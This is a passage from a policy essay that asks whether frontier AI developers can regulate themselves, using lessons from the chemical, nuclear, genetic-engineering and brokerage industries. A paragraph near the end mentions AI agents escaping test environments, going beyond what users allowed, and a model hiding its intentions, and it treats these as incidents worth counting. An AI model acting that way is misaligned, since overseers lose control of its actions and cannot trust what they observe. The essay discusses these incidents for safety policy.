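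Political progress is uncertain. In July, Demis Hassabis told Axios he hoped the U.S.-led AI watchdog he had called for would be running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The Trump administration then circulated a draft order to create such a body, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

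If these companies go ahead without a law, they may copy the brokers' organisation in name only. Meta or xAI could decline to join, and a member could leave after a bad report. The founders could not ban anyone from the market, and a serious attempt to punish a rival might bring an antitrust suit. The result would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA, although compulsory outside testing of members would make it better than Responsible Care.

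### Which conditions frontier AI meets

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people outside the industry who know enough to judge a company. The four cases suggest further conditions, but they cannot prove that any one condition is essential, because the nuclear industry had nearly all of them at once.

| Condition | Chemicals, before outside checks | Nuclear power | Genetic engineering | Brokers | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
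|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Shared reputation | Very strong | Fear of a public backlash | Weak | Partial |
| Few members | About 180 | Several dozen | A small research field | More than 3,000 | Roughly six to twelve |
| Visible conduct | Emissions, but not daily practice | To peers and the regulator | Largely through publication | To inspectors | Poor |
| Real penalties | None used | Peer pressure, premiums, shutdown | Loss of grants from 1976 | Fines and bans | Weak in the United States, stronger in Europe |
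| State ready to act | Not behind the codes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unpredictably |

Frontier AI's clearest advantage for a voluntary scheme is its small number of companies. Six chief executives can meet in one room, and each can notice if another stops cooperating. But a small number isn't enough, because new developers, including Chinese ones, can enter the AI race without joining the scheme. The brokers' organisation supervises thousands of competing firms because it can punish them, so a small number isn't essential either.

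A failure at one AI company would harm the others only in some cases. A catastrophe might lead governments to restrict all of them, and the talks about a standards body suggest that their leaders know this. But after a smaller failure, OpenAI's customers can switch to Anthropic the same day, so a rival may gain. Nuclear operators had no such reason to welcome each other's troubles. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the effort to the others.

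The most serious gap is that outsiders can't see how companies behave. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report their emissions, and they noted that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI is one of them, since companies use different thresholds and keep their strongest models to themselves, and outsiders could not confirm nearly half of what companies promised the White House in 2023. Developers could reduce the gap by inspecting each other, as nuclear operators do. Rivals would worry about trade secrets, but giving outside evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic has offered to do, may be a way around this.

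Penalties for AI developers are weak, at least in America. The Joint Commitment has none, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. The federal government can act, as it did in June 2026 when export controls removed two Anthropic models from public use. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is useful to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations partly because plant operators know what could lead the commission to close a plant. An AI developer that cannot predict what will lead the government to act has a reason to build relationships with officials, but not necessarily to take more care.

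### A risk with no accident record

Sceptics can object that none of these industries is a good guide to AI. Researchers could count chemical accidents at thousands of plants over 14 years, and nuclear operators could learn from a partial meltdown. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so an industry scheme for AI could work badly and still look successful for a long time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good scheme would keep the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and a bad one would leave it at 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% under the good scheme and about 60% under the bad one, so ten such years would be only weak evidence that the companies were taking enough care.

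Meltdowns were too rare for the nuclear industry to measure its progress by, so its institute tracked smaller, more frequent events, such as emergency shutdowns. AI companies could likewise count the times an agent escapes its test environment or goes beyond what its user allowed. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone, so such incidents may be frequent enough to track. But nuclear engineers understood fairly well how a faulty valve could lead to a meltdown, while AI engineers do not know how often an escaped agent leads to something worse. A model that hides its intentions might also cause no small incidents at all.

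The objection weakens any confident forecast from other industries, including the forecast that voluntary AI schemes will fail as Responsible Care did. But it doesn't support leaving the companies alone, because a promise is hardest to check when nobody can measure its results. Genetic engineering is the closest of the four cases to a risk with no track record. Its scientists began with strict precautions and relaxed them as evidence came in, and they asked the government to take part from the start.
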